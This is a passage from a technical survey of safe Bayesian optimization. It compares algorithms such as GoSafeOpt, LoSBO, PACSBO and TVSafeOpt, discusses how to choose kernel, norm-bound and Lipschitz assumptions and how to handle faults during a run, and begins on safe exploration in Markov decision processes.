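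Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with six state variables and two adjustable parameters, in 20 runs of 200 trials each. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, which was already close to the best setting in its region. GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value from a grid search, inside the tolerance of ε = 0.1. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures occurred during local exploration, not while it was testing settings outside the safe set.

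In a path-following task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt and a version of SafeOpt designed to handle more parameters than the original had no unsafe trials. An optimizer that only discourages unsafe trials found equally good settings but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

### Choosing an algorithm

Most of these comparisons used random functions that matched the algorithm's own model, and the differences were often small, so what the user can measure and assume is a better basis for choosing a method than the published rankings. GoOSE suits problems where exploratory trials must be kept few and a good optimizer is already available. StageOpt is simpler and suits problems where safety is easier to measure than performance. GoSafeOpt is worth the extra preparation only if there is reason to expect a better region elsewhere and the machine allows controller parameters to be switched during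 a trial. Recent methods that drop the norm bound mainly change the confidence intervals, so whether to use them is a separate choice.

| Algorithm | Needed beyond SafeOpt's assumptions | Settings | Optimum it aims for | Guarantee besides safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt-MC | A certified setting for every context that occurs | Grid | Reachable, for each context | Within ε after enough trials |
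| StageOpt | Nothing | Grid | Reachable | Separate trial bounds for expansion and optimization |
| GoOSE | An ordinary optimizer | Grid | Reachable | Keeps the optimizer's guarantees, apart from a limited number of safety measurements |
| SGP-UCB | Functions drawn from known GPs and a rich seed set, but no L | Grid | Best setting that is safe by a margin ε | Bound on total shortfall |
| ISE | Nothing, and no L | Continuous | None (exploration only) | Uncertainty vanishes if the safe set stops growing |
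| ISE-BO | Nothing, and no L | Continuous, but grid in the proof | Reachable according to the GP | Any chosen certainty about the best setting |
| GoSafeOpt | Full state measurements, Ξ, L_s, repeatable behaviour and a controller that can switch | Grid | Global, if discoverable | Within ε after enough trials |

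## Setting the kernel, norm bound and Lipschitz constant

Every algorithm described so far requires the user to choose the Lipschitz constant L, the kernel and its length scale, the norm bound B and a limit on the noise before the first trial. The safety proofs assume these choices are correct. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, a user with a hard safety requirement can't make them by trial and error, because the requirement already applies to the first trial.

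Measurements can show that a choice of L or B is too small, but no amount of data can show that it is large enough. If the values at two settings imply a slope of 3, then L must be at least 3, and the function may still be steeper between those settings. Similarly, with the drone's kernel, a function that is 2 at the seed and 0 at a setting 0.05 away must have a norm of at least 2.3, so B must be at least 2.3. More data can raise either minimum.

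### The slope limit

In the eleven-setting example, the threshold was 0, the assumed L was 2, and a lower bound of 0.45 at the setting 0.5 certified every setting from 0.3 to 0.7. If the true L is 4, the same lower bound supports only the settings within 0.1125 of 0.5, which are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.3 and 0.7, which SafeOpt would probably try next, the function could be as low as 0.45 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.35.

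If L is too large, exploration slows or stops. Suppose the true value at the seed setting of 0.5 is 0.55. With L = 5, the lower bound there must reach 0.5 before SafeOpt can certify a neighbouring setting, so it needs more trials at the seed. With L = 6, the lower bound would have to reach 0.6, which is above the true value, so the run never leaves the seed.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. For example, if one extra percent of heater power can raise an oven's final temperature by at most 3 °C, L is 3 °C per percent. When there are several inputs in different units, an engineer can set a separate limit for each and add up the possible changes. A slope taken from a simulation needs a margin, since the simulated response may be smoother than the machine's.

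A function's slope can become extreme near the edge of stability. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. If the state starts at 1, it is a¹⁰⁰⁰ after 1,000 steps. The slope of this function is about 0.04 at a = 0.99, 1,000 at a = 1 and 21 million at a = 1.01. A limit on the slope that holds across this whole range would make exploration impossible.

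The slope test doesn't need such a limit. If the function is continuous, L only has to bound the slope where the function is at or above the threshold. Along a straight path from a safe setting x, the function can't fall to the threshold h in a distance shorter than (f(x) − h)/L, however steeply it falls afterwards. If "safe" means that the final state in the example is at most 1, then L = 1,000 is enough. Exploration is still slow, because a trial at a = 0.99 extends the certified range by only about 0.001.

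### The kernel and the length scale

An engineer may know whether a small change in a setting could cause a kink or a jump, which helps in choosing the type of kernel. The length scale is harder to judge. Users can estimate it from similar machines or a simulation, and many refit it during the run, which creates other problems.

A length scale that is too long makes the intervals too narrow and also changes the norm. For example, a one-dimensional bump with the shape of a squared exponential kernel has norm 1 under that kernel. If the assumed length scale is 1.4 times the true one, the norm is 1.9. At √2 (about 1.41) times or more, the norm is infinite, so no value of B is valid.

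Assuming too long a length scale does less harm with the Matérn kernel used for the drone, because the norm stays finite. But if the assumed length scale is four times too long, the norm of a function of one variable can still be up to eight times as large. A user who knows that the norm is 10 under the true length scale might need B = 80.

Shortening the length scale for caution can also raise the norm, though by less. With a length scale five times too short, the norm can be up to 2.2 times as large. A user who shortens the length scale therefore has to reconsider the norm bound B as well.

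### Why engineering knowledge does not give a norm bound

The mathematical literature contains many formulas for the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues review them and find none that gives an upper bound on the norm from realistic knowledge about a machine.

Some formulas for the norm use the function's values at finitely many inputs. They require exact values, but real experiments give noisy ones, and in numerical use they generally give lower bounds on the norm. Other formulas split the function into components determined by the kernel and take a weighted sum of their squares, so an engineer would have to know the size of every component.

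For many common kernels, these components are waves of different frequencies, and the norm penalizes fast variation. Under a squared exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength equals the length scale is weighted about 19,000 times as heavily as a slow trend of the same height. A ripple with a height of 0.0001 would therefore add more to the norm than a trend with a height of 1. An engineer may be sure that a drone's performance has no visible ripples, but can hardly rule out ripples much smaller than the noise.

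A known slope limit does not help either, because the earlier inequality for the Matérn kernel gives only another lower limit on the norm. A function whose steepest slope is s must have a norm of at least s × length scale / √3.

Fiedler and colleagues say only that a reliable bound is impossible to derive "at present", so someone may still find a way. Until then, the norm bound B is the least well-founded of the assumptions.

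| Assumption | What could justify it | If it is too cautious | If it is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | Physical rates of change or a detailed simulation | Smaller steps, or none | Unsafe settings pass the slope test |
| Length scale | Similar machines or a simulation | Each trial certifies few settings | Intervals are narrow around wrong values |
| Type of kernel | Knowledge of possible kinks and jumps | Slower expansion | The function may have no finite norm |
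| Norm bound B | No known practical method | The run may never start | Intervals miss the function |
| Noise limit | Repeated trials at the seed | Wider margins | A lucky reading certifies an unsafe setting |

The noise is the easiest of these to check safely, because the user can repeat trials at the seed setting as often as needed. But 30 repetitions without a large error only show, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur in less than about 10% of trials there. The noise may also be stronger at other settings.

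### How much harm a wrong value does

Fiedler, Menn and their co-authors measured the effect of a wrong norm bound in the same 2024 study that tested the intervals with β = 2. They again used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel, and ran every algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The safety threshold was slightly below the function's average value, so part of the range was always unsafe.

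The first algorithm in the table is SafeOpt with β = 2. The next three use the computable multiplier with different values of B and a permitted failure probability of 1%. The last is LoSBO, the paper's own algorithm, which certifies settings without a norm bound. Performance is the function's value at the setting the model predicts to be best, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

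| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | The same on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

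The guarantee should hold for every function. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times that limit.

Choosing a generous norm bound doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps more runs from starting. The correct value kept almost a third from starting, and a value twice as high kept more than two thirds from starting. The performance column makes this look less serious than it is. If the runs that never started kept their first setting, those settings must have scored at least 66% on average with B = 20. Someone who starts from a poor controller would lose much more.

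The study also tested the length scale, this time with functions from a Matérn kernel. When the GP's length scale was four times too long, Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the average can't be higher than the worst case. The journal version, published six months later, repeats both. If either figure is correct, the worst function had a violation rate of at least 9.43%, far above the permitted 1%.

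A length scale five times too short reduced performance even more than one that was too long. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions hardly affected performance as long as the length scale was right. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, because sums of Matérn bumps have no finite norm under a squared exponential kernel. In practice, the length scale may matter more than the type of kernel.

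### Certifying with a slope limit alone

LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It uses the rule described earlier, in which a reading y at x certifies x′ if y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. If the noise ε never exceeds E, the proof takes one line:

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d(x,x') = y - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

So if the seeds are safe, every setting LoSBO certifies is safe too. This guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the GP. The kernel, the length scale and β only influence which safe setting the algorithm tries next, so the user can change them during the run without affecting safety. The argument also works if the noise limit varies between settings, or if the user knows some other limit on how far the function can fall over a given distance. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB applies the same rule without a grid.

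LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore every reachable point. Its safe set depends on single readings, so, unlike in SafeOpt, narrowing a confidence interval with repeated measurements does not certify any points as safe.

Suppose the true value at a setting is 0.55, the threshold is 0, L is 2 and the noise can reach 0.3 in either direction. With E = 0.3, a reading of 0.55 lets LoSBO certify settings up to 0.125 away. Averaging a hundred readings would give the value almost exactly, but LoSBO can use only the highest of them. Even a perfect average would not let it certify settings up to 0.275 away, which it could do if it knew the true value.

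Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they saw none in their experiments. They point out that the user can adjust β if progress is poor. This may help the algorithm choose better trials, but it can't enlarge the distance that a reading certifies as safe.

The experiments also gave LoSBO very good information. They set the slope limit L 10% above each function's calculated steepest slope, and the noise limit at twice its true value. No experiment used an L that was too low, so the results show how useful a correct slope limit is but not how well LoSBO copes with a wrong one. Halving L can lead directly to an unsafe trial, as the eleven-setting example shows.

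SafeOpt's noise setting may also have put it at a disadvantage. According to the description of the comparison, the real errors never exceeded 0.01, but the GP assumed a noise variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. With B = 10 and a prior variance of 1, this makes the computable interval after one measurement about ±1.03. An assumed standard deviation of 0.01 would give ±0.14. LoSBO's noise margin was 0.02. The noise setting, rather than the norm bound, may therefore explain why some of the runs never started.

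Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. This is true for someone who has only data, in which case LoSBO just replaces one guess with another. But L has a physical meaning, so an engineer can sometimes get it from a source other than the data, and a colleague can check the reasoning. LoSBO is the better-founded choice when such knowledge exists.

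### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps the norm bound but calculates it during the run. The norm of the GP's predicted function is easy to compute, but it tends to lie below the true norm, so using it directly as the bound would be too optimistic. The gap tends to shrink as measurements fill the range.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, therefore train a neural network on artificial functions with known norms, so that it learns to predict the true norm from the norm of the prediction and the density of the measurements. As a safeguard, the algorithm also generates q random functions ρ₁ to ρ_q that agree with the data, and requires

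$$B \ge \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\|\rho_j\|_k + (\text{largest} - \text{smallest possible norm})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}}$$

If the norms can range from 0 to 100, using 1,000 random functions and δ = 0.01 adds about 5 to their average norm. The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is no higher than the expected norm of such random functions.

In the 2025 version, Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a ranking. The algorithm sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest, and uses either the largest one left or the neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. With the settings in their experiments, it can discard nearly 80. The method now requires the true norm and the random norms to be independent draws from the same distribution.

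The user has to choose how the random functions are made, and this choice largely determines the result. Each function is a sum of 500 bumps with heights between −1 and 1, apart from a few bumps that make it fit the data. Without noise, its squared norm splits exactly into two parts:

$$\|\rho\|_k^2 = \|\text{smallest function that fits the data}\|_k^2 + \|\text{random remainder}\|_k^2$$

The first part is the lower limit that the data already provide. Everything above it comes from the random remainder, which depends on the chosen number and height of the bumps. Before any measurements, the typical norm is about 13, or about 26 if the user allows heights between −2 and 2 instead. The remainder shrinks as measurements fill the range, but a safe learner has few measurements at the start and none in the unsafe part.

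In a test with 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, well within the permitted rate. But these functions were also sums of random bumps, and their norms were between 1 and 10, below the typical starting value of 13, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other kinds of functions. In another example, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt was too slow to find the best setting with B = 25 and tried unsafe settings with B = 1, while the new method found the best setting safely.

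The formal guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. The experiments allowed a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and a 1% chance that the noise would break the interval, so the stated probability of a safe run is about 89%. The extension from one round to the whole run is doubtful too, because the proof gives both the same failure probability. According to the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate so far, which is too low if any single estimate is too low. A cautious user could divide the permitted failure probability among the rounds. To keep the total below 1% over 20 rounds, each round would need about 13,000 random functions instead of 1,000.

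The use of local norms is a more robust contribution of this work. Tokmak and colleagues draw cubes of several sizes around each tried setting and estimate a separate norm for each cube. A function's norm on a small region is never larger than its norm on the whole range, and it can be much smaller if the function is steep only in the unsafe part. With local norms, the method can therefore be less cautious than with a global norm, but each local estimate still depends on the same assumption about random functions.

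The authors acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. They argue that every alternative also restricts the possible functions, and that theirs at least lets the data change the bound.

### Choosing plausible functions instead of a number

In their 2026 work on function-based uncertainty, Tokmak and colleagues compute their intervals without a norm, using many generated functions that agree with the data. The user chooses a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for their sizes. The shapes can include jumps, and the distribution can allow occasional very large values, neither of which is easy to express with an ordinary GP.

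This is easier to check than a norm bound. An engineer can plot 20 of the generated functions and judge whether a real machine could behave like that. But safety depends on rare functions that drop sharply just beyond the last trial, and 20 plots will probably not include one.

The paper also states that such a guarantee no longer covers the worst case. It holds on average over the functions in the model, so a machine with an unusual function can fail far more often than the stated rate. The way the generated functions are adapted to the data is also a modelling choice, and generally differs from the exact result of probability theory. The method suits someone who knows what kinds of response to expect, for example from many similar machines, but has no reliable limit on slope or norm.

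### Limiting the rate of violations

It is possible to avoid assumptions about the function entirely if some unsafe trials are acceptable. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust the width of the intervals according to how often trials turn out to be unsafe. In simplified form, the multiplier changes after each trial as follows:

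$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(v_t - \alpha)$$

Here v_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, α is the target rate of violations, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, an unsafe trial raises β by 0.9 and a safe one lowers it by 0.1, so nine safe trials cancel one unsafe trial.

Adding up these changes over T trials shows why the rate stays under control:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = \alpha T + \frac{\beta_{T+1} - \beta_1}{\eta}$$

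If the algorithm returns to the seed whenever β exceeds some maximum, β can't keep growing. For example, with a starting value of 2 and a maximum of 5, there can be at most 14 unsafe trials out of 100. A slightly lower α reduces this limit to 10. None of this depends on the kernel, the norm or the slope. A poor model only makes the algorithm learn less from its trials.

But the method learns from violations, so it needs a system that survives them and a way to recognize them. It could suit a process where a violation means a rejected product, but not a drone that breaks when it crashes.

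### Learning the assumptions from related tasks

*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses data from earlier tasks to choose the GP's prior, including its kernel. A factory that tunes many machines of the same type could use data from the first machines this way when tuning later ones. The method looks for a prior whose confidence intervals are as narrow as possible but still contain the measurements from earlier tasks often enough. In tests on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors helped the optimizer find good settings faster while maintaining safety.

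This is closer to how engineers gain experience than guessing B is. It replaces an assumption about one function with an assumption about a group of functions, namely that the new machine resembles the earlier ones. A worn bearing or a different load could make that false. Someone also has to collect the earlier data, and if they include only safe settings, they provide little information about how steeply performance falls outside the safe range.

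The number of earlier tasks limits how much confidence they can provide, however many measurements each one contains. Suppose the intervals covered the whole function on all of 20 earlier machines. Even if the new machine is picked at random from the same group, the factory can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of the intervals missing any part of its function is below about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 machines with no misses.

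## Faults that appear during a run and how to respond

During a run, the operator can judge whether something is wrong only from the readings and the model's confidence intervals. Some of the obvious remedies are harmless, but others remove the safety guarantee even though the run seems to continue as before.

### The safe set stops growing

Exploration may stop because the learner has reached the edge of the safe region, its intervals are still too wide, or the next grid point is too far away. The interval at a setting on the edge usually shows which cause applies. In the earlier example with eleven settings, the threshold is 0, L is 2 and neighbours are 0.1 apart, so a setting needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 to certify the next one.

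| Interval at the edge | Likely cause | Response | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.05, 0.45] | Interval too wide | More trials there | Yes |
| [0.14, 0.18] | Grid too coarse | Add grid points in between | Yes, if L and B hold for the finer grid |
| [0.00, 0.03] | True boundary | Stop there, or find a seed beyond it | Yes, if the new seed is safe |

Narrowing a wide interval can take so long that a working run looks stalled. With B = 10, a noise level of 0.1 and the computable multiplier, narrowing the interval to ±0.1 at one setting takes about 200 trials, compared with four when the multiplier β is 2.

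If the interval is [0.14, 0.18], more trials won't help, because even the upper end is below the required 0.2. A new grid point 0.05 away would need a lower bound of only 0.1. Adding it doesn't change the computable multiplier, which covers every input at once. However, B must bound the norm over the whole range, not just the original grid. A multiplier that depends on the number of grid points must be calculated for the finest grid from the start.

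Variants that certify settings with the GP's own lower bound need a different check. The operator can calculate the lower bound the next setting would have after a thousand more trials at the edge with the same average result. In the earlier drone calculation with B = 10, no number of trials at the seed could certify the nearest grid point. A grid three times as fine would let that run progress, though in tiny steps.

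An operator who lowers B, β or L only because the safe set has stopped growing no longer has a guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues found that too large a norm bound can leave a run stuck, but a stalled run doesn't show that the bound is too large. A new physical argument can justify a smaller L, because it would have been just as valid before the run.

### A reading falls below the threshold

Suppose the interval at a setting is [0.05, 0.25], the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reading is −0.1. If the interval is right, noise lowered the reading by at least 0.15. With Gaussian noise and a true value of 0.05, that happens in about 7% of trials, so the reading is weak evidence of a fault. A reading of −0.5 or lower would occur about once in 50 million trials, so an assumption is almost certainly wrong.

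Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, apply a test of this kind to every reading, whether or not it is below the threshold. With one standard way of dividing δ among the rounds, their alarm goes off when

$$|y_t - \mu_{t-1}(x_t)| > q_t\,\big(\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) + \sigma_n\big), \qquad q_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\pi^2t^2}{3\,\delta}}$$

In round 10 with δ = 0.01, q is about 4.6. With a noise level of 0.1, the alarm triggers only at a deviation of at least 0.68 where the model's standard deviation is 0.05, and at least 1.8 where it is 0.3. The test therefore misses large errors at uncertain settings, which a safe learner tends to choose. The calculation of its false-alarm rate also assumes that the function is a random draw from the GP. Old and new intervals that do not overlap are another sign that an assumption has failed.

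To find out which assumption failed, the operator should repeat trials at the seed, because the suspect setting may be dangerous. If the average at the seed has changed, the system has drifted. If the average is the same but a few readings are far off, the noise is sometimes larger than assumed. If nothing has changed at the seed, the kernel, B or L is probably wrong.

The guarantee covers the run as a whole, so after a confirmed violation it no longer applies to the remaining trials. All certificates rely on the same kernel, B and L, so an error at one setting makes the certificates for distant settings doubtful too.

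Repeated measurements at a single setting remain useful because their average doesn't depend on the kernel. For example, if nine fresh readings average 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.03, so the true value is very probably above 0. The operator can use such settings as seeds for a new run with revised assumptions, provided the noise is well behaved and the system isn't drifting.

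If someone aborts a trial, there may be no reading. Stenger and colleagues describe two common substitutes, a fixed penalty and an artificial data point based on a pessimistic prediction. Both steer the search away from the area of the aborted trial, but the proofs don't cover invented readings, and a large penalty can create a sudden drop that the GP can't model. Deleting low readings is worse, because the remaining errors then average above zero and the lower bounds become too high.

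### Refitting the kernel

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, users often refit the length scale during the run by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. But the proofs behind β assume a single kernel fixed before the first trial. In the betting argument described earlier, the gambler's stakes come from that kernel and never depend on future noise. An operator who picks the kernel after seeing the readings may pick the one that happens to fit the noise best.

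Refitted length scales also tend to be too long. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) show this in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* with a function that is almost straight except for one bump. Under the GP model, the function varies similarly everywhere, so measurements on the straight part favour a long length scale, and the intervals miss the bump. In their test, a method that averages over many plausible length scales overestimated the true one by a factor of about two. A safe learner is especially prone to this error because it collects data only in the safe region, and a steep drop may lie just outside.

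Their own algorithm, A-GP-UCB, shortens the length scale over time and raises the norm bound to match. With d inputs and slowly growing factors g(t) and b(t), the rules are

$$\text{length scale}_t = \frac{\text{length scale}_0}{g(t)}, \qquad B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0$$

Eventually the model is broad enough to include the true function, and the intervals become valid. Until then they may be wrong, which leads an ordinary optimizer to run some poor trials but could lead a safe learner to destroy the machine.

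The same paper states that the intervals stay valid when the kernel changes between rounds, as long as each kernel is chosen using only earlier data and B_t bounds the function's norm under each kernel. The only proof given is a statement that the fixed-kernel argument carries over. That argument uses a supermartingale, and the paper doesn't show why its expected value would still not grow when earlier readings influence the kernel, so a safe learner should not rely on this result.

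Writing down a list of kernels before the run avoids the problem. With 20 length scales and a failure probability of δ/20 for each, all 20 sets of intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator can switch between them at any time. In the earlier example with B = 10, β after one measurement rises only from 13.7 to 14.5. However, each kernel needs its own valid norm bound, and a length scale that is too long may not have one.

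It is simpler to certify settings with the original kernel and use the refitted one only to choose among certified settings. This preserves safety, but not the guarantee of full exploration. If the refitted length scale is much shorter than the assumed one, the operator should restart from the seed with a shorter length scale and discard the old intervals, because SafeOpt would otherwise intersect them with the new ones and keep certificates based on the abandoned kernel. The norm bound B may also have to rise, by up to a factor of four if the operator halves the length scales of four inputs.

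Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, offer intervals that allow for an unknown length scale. They start from a probability distribution over length scales, update it with the data, and find a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The interval uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale in that range, with the multiplier

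$$\gamma\left(\beta + \frac{2\,\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\text{longest}_i}{\text{shortest}_i}}$$

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared readings, β is the largest multiplier needed within the range, and γ here is a ratio of length scales, not the information gain.

If the range for one input is 0.05 to 0.2, then γ = 2. With 25 readings of about 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the multiplier exceeds 200, far too large to certify anything. Capone and colleagues agree that the proven values are impractical and set the scaling factor to 2 in their experiments. On a robot-arm dataset with 850 training points, their intervals missed 8% of the test values, compared with 98% for a GP with an ordinary refit. On Boston house prices, the miss rates were 19% and 41% with 50 training points, and 35% and 48% with 450.

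The method is a better heuristic than an ordinary refit, but such error rates are far too high for a safe learner. The theory also requires the function to be a random draw from a GP, and according to the paper, it has no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a norm bound. Many safe-learning experiments keep the kernel fixed. Stenger and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Wischnewski and co-workers that reported safety violations due to wrong GP settings, but add that it is often unclear how to choose these settings for a truly unknown function.

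### Noise with large errors or uneven strength

Repeated trials may show that readings vary more at some settings than at others. If the noise is sub-Gaussian everywhere, the operator can set R to the value for the noisiest setting. The guarantee still holds, but the intervals are wider than necessary at the other settings. Heavy-tailed noise is harder to handle because its large errors are too frequent for any value of R.

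For this case, the December 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues replaces R with simulated errors. In each round t, the algorithm draws m_t errors from a model of the noise and records the largest absolute value, ε̄_t. With a single unknown function, m_t is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\nu)^{m_t} \le \frac{6\,\kappa}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

Here ν is the permitted chance that the real error in a round exceeds ε̄_t, and κ is the permitted chance that the simulated errors were too small to ensure this. The experiments used ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, which requires 71 simulated errors in the first round and 171 in round 200. The multiplier is then

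$$\beta_t = B + \frac{1}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{t}\bar\varepsilon_i^{\,2}}$$

where λ_t, which is always below 1, is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + σ_n²I)⁻¹.

This bound is wide even for well-behaved noise. For 25 measurements at the same setting in the earlier example, β would be about 24 instead of 14. The method also requires a known norm and a noise model that the algorithm can sample from. An operator could build the model from repeated trials, but trials repeated at the seed don't measure the noise at other settings, where it may be greater.

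The theorem gives a probability of 1 − ν that the whole run is safe, but its proof limits the chance of an excessive error only for each round separately. With ν = 0.1, the chance of at least one such error in 20 rounds could be 88%. The intervals can still hold after such an error, because only the sum of squared errors matters, but the proof doesn't calculate the probability that they do. Dividing ν among 200 rounds to keep the total chance of an excessive error at 1% would take 150,000 to 360,000 simulated errors per round. Generating them takes little computation, but their larger maximum would widen the intervals further.

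In a test with small uniform noise, the new method performed about as well as standard safe optimization. In another test, the noise followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution and grew with the setting. The standard method tried unsafe settings, while the new method stayed safe. However, the standard method's noise limit, R, was 0.00001, and the noise at a setting of 0.5 was about 10,000 times as large. The test shows how harmful a badly wrong noise limit is, but not how the two methods compare when R is sensible. The robot-arm simulation described earlier used normally distributed noise, so it didn't test heavy tails.

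### The system drifts

Wear, temperature changes or a patient's adaptation to treatment can make certified settings, including the seed, unsafe. If sensors can measure the cause, as with temperature, the operator can treat it as a context variable. Otherwise the algorithm has to let certificates expire.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, do this in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. It assumes a known limit Δ on how much the function can change at any setting from one round to the next. The limit may differ between rounds. In each round, the algorithm widens every old interval by Δ at both ends before intersecting it with the new one. A setting x′ is in the safe set only if some previously safe setting x satisfies

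$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') - \Delta \ge h$$

Suppose Δ = 0.02, L = 2, h = 0, and a setting has a lower bound of 0.30. If no new data raise that bound, it falls by 0.02 per round. After five rounds, the setting can no longer certify a neighbour 0.1 away, and after fifteen it loses its own certificate. The kernel also reduces the weight of old data. In one of the paper's tests, the correlation between values at the same setting fell to 0.61 after 15 rounds and 0.14 after 30.

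Every setting in the safe set is safe in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that L, B and Δ are correct. B must also limit how the function varies over time, and the seed needs a margin of at least Δ. Repeated trials at the seed can show that Δ is too small, but other settings may drift faster than the seed. If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm stops. It is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal setting only if the system stops changing, and the region it can reach shrinks as the total change allowed for increases.

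Li and colleagues tested TVSafeOpt on a simulated problem in which a circular safe region moved back and forth, so the seed was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt kept treating the seed as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set in time and had a 77% smaller total shortfall. In a simulation of three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its total shortfall was 75% larger. Some unsafe settings remained. The theorem makes this very unlikely when its conditions hold, so at least one of them probably did not.

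A limit Δ on gradual change is of little use against a sudden fault such as a damaged propeller. The fault could occur in any round, so Δ would have to be large in every round, and exploration would stop. When Holzapfel and colleagues' alarm goes off, their algorithm instead switches to a backup controller, deletes all data and starts again. In their quadcopter experiments, the algorithm stayed safe through changes that made standard safe optimization fail.

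Holzapfel and colleagues need a backup controller that is safe under all conditions and a minimum time between changes. They must also assume that the alarm detects every relevant change, and that the controller in use when a change occurs doesn't crash the drone before the switch to the backup. They therefore assume that the first trial after a change, which is the most dangerous one, is safe.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adapts SafeOpt to medical treatment, keeping the rate of violations near a chosen target. If new patients may differ from those in the earlier data, the algorithm first observes for some rounds and then reweights the earlier cases. It can also return to a safe fallback treatment. These steps address changes in the patient population, but a limit on the rate of change or a reliable alarm is still needed when a single patient adapts to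 treatment.

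## Exploring a space of states without getting trapped

An engineer tuning a controller can try any certified setting next. A rover on unknown ground can only measure a place by driving there, so it also needs a safe route in and out.

Researchers usually describe this task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a rule for where each action leads. For a rover, the states can be the cells of a map.

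### A safe valley with no way out

Suppose a rover can drive down any slope but can climb at most 0.47 m from one cell to the next. Six cells lie in a row:

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The rover starts at C and can move freely between B, C and D. It can't reach A because the climb from B is 0.8 m, although a rover at A could drive down safely. E and F form a valley. The rover can drive safely from D to E and on to F, but the climb back from E to D is also 0.8 m, so it can never leave. An algorithm that checks only whether the next move is safe would let the rover drive in.

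Now suppose a ramp with cells at 1.4 m and 1.7 m also connects F to C. The valley is then harmless, but the rover can't know this until it has measured the ramp. It can safely drive down the ramp first, because it can retrace each step. After that, it may also take the drop from D to E, since a certified route leads back.

### The 2016 algorithm step by step

Moldovan and Abbeel had already required that the system be able to return, but their method solves a large optimization problem at every step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, reduces this computation by handling the question of which states are safe separately from the question of which routes exist. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, fits a GP to a safety feature g(s), which must be at least h in every state the system visits. The algorithm assumes that the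 user knows T(s, a), the state that action a leads to from state s.

The first set contains the states that pass SafeOpt's slope test:

$$S_t = \{s : \ell_t(s') - L\,d(s',s) \ge h \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1}\}$$

Here Ŝ_{t−1} is the set that the system was allowed to visit in the previous round. The next two sets describe arriving and returning in one move:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S) = \hat S \cup \{T(s,a) : s \in \hat S\}$$

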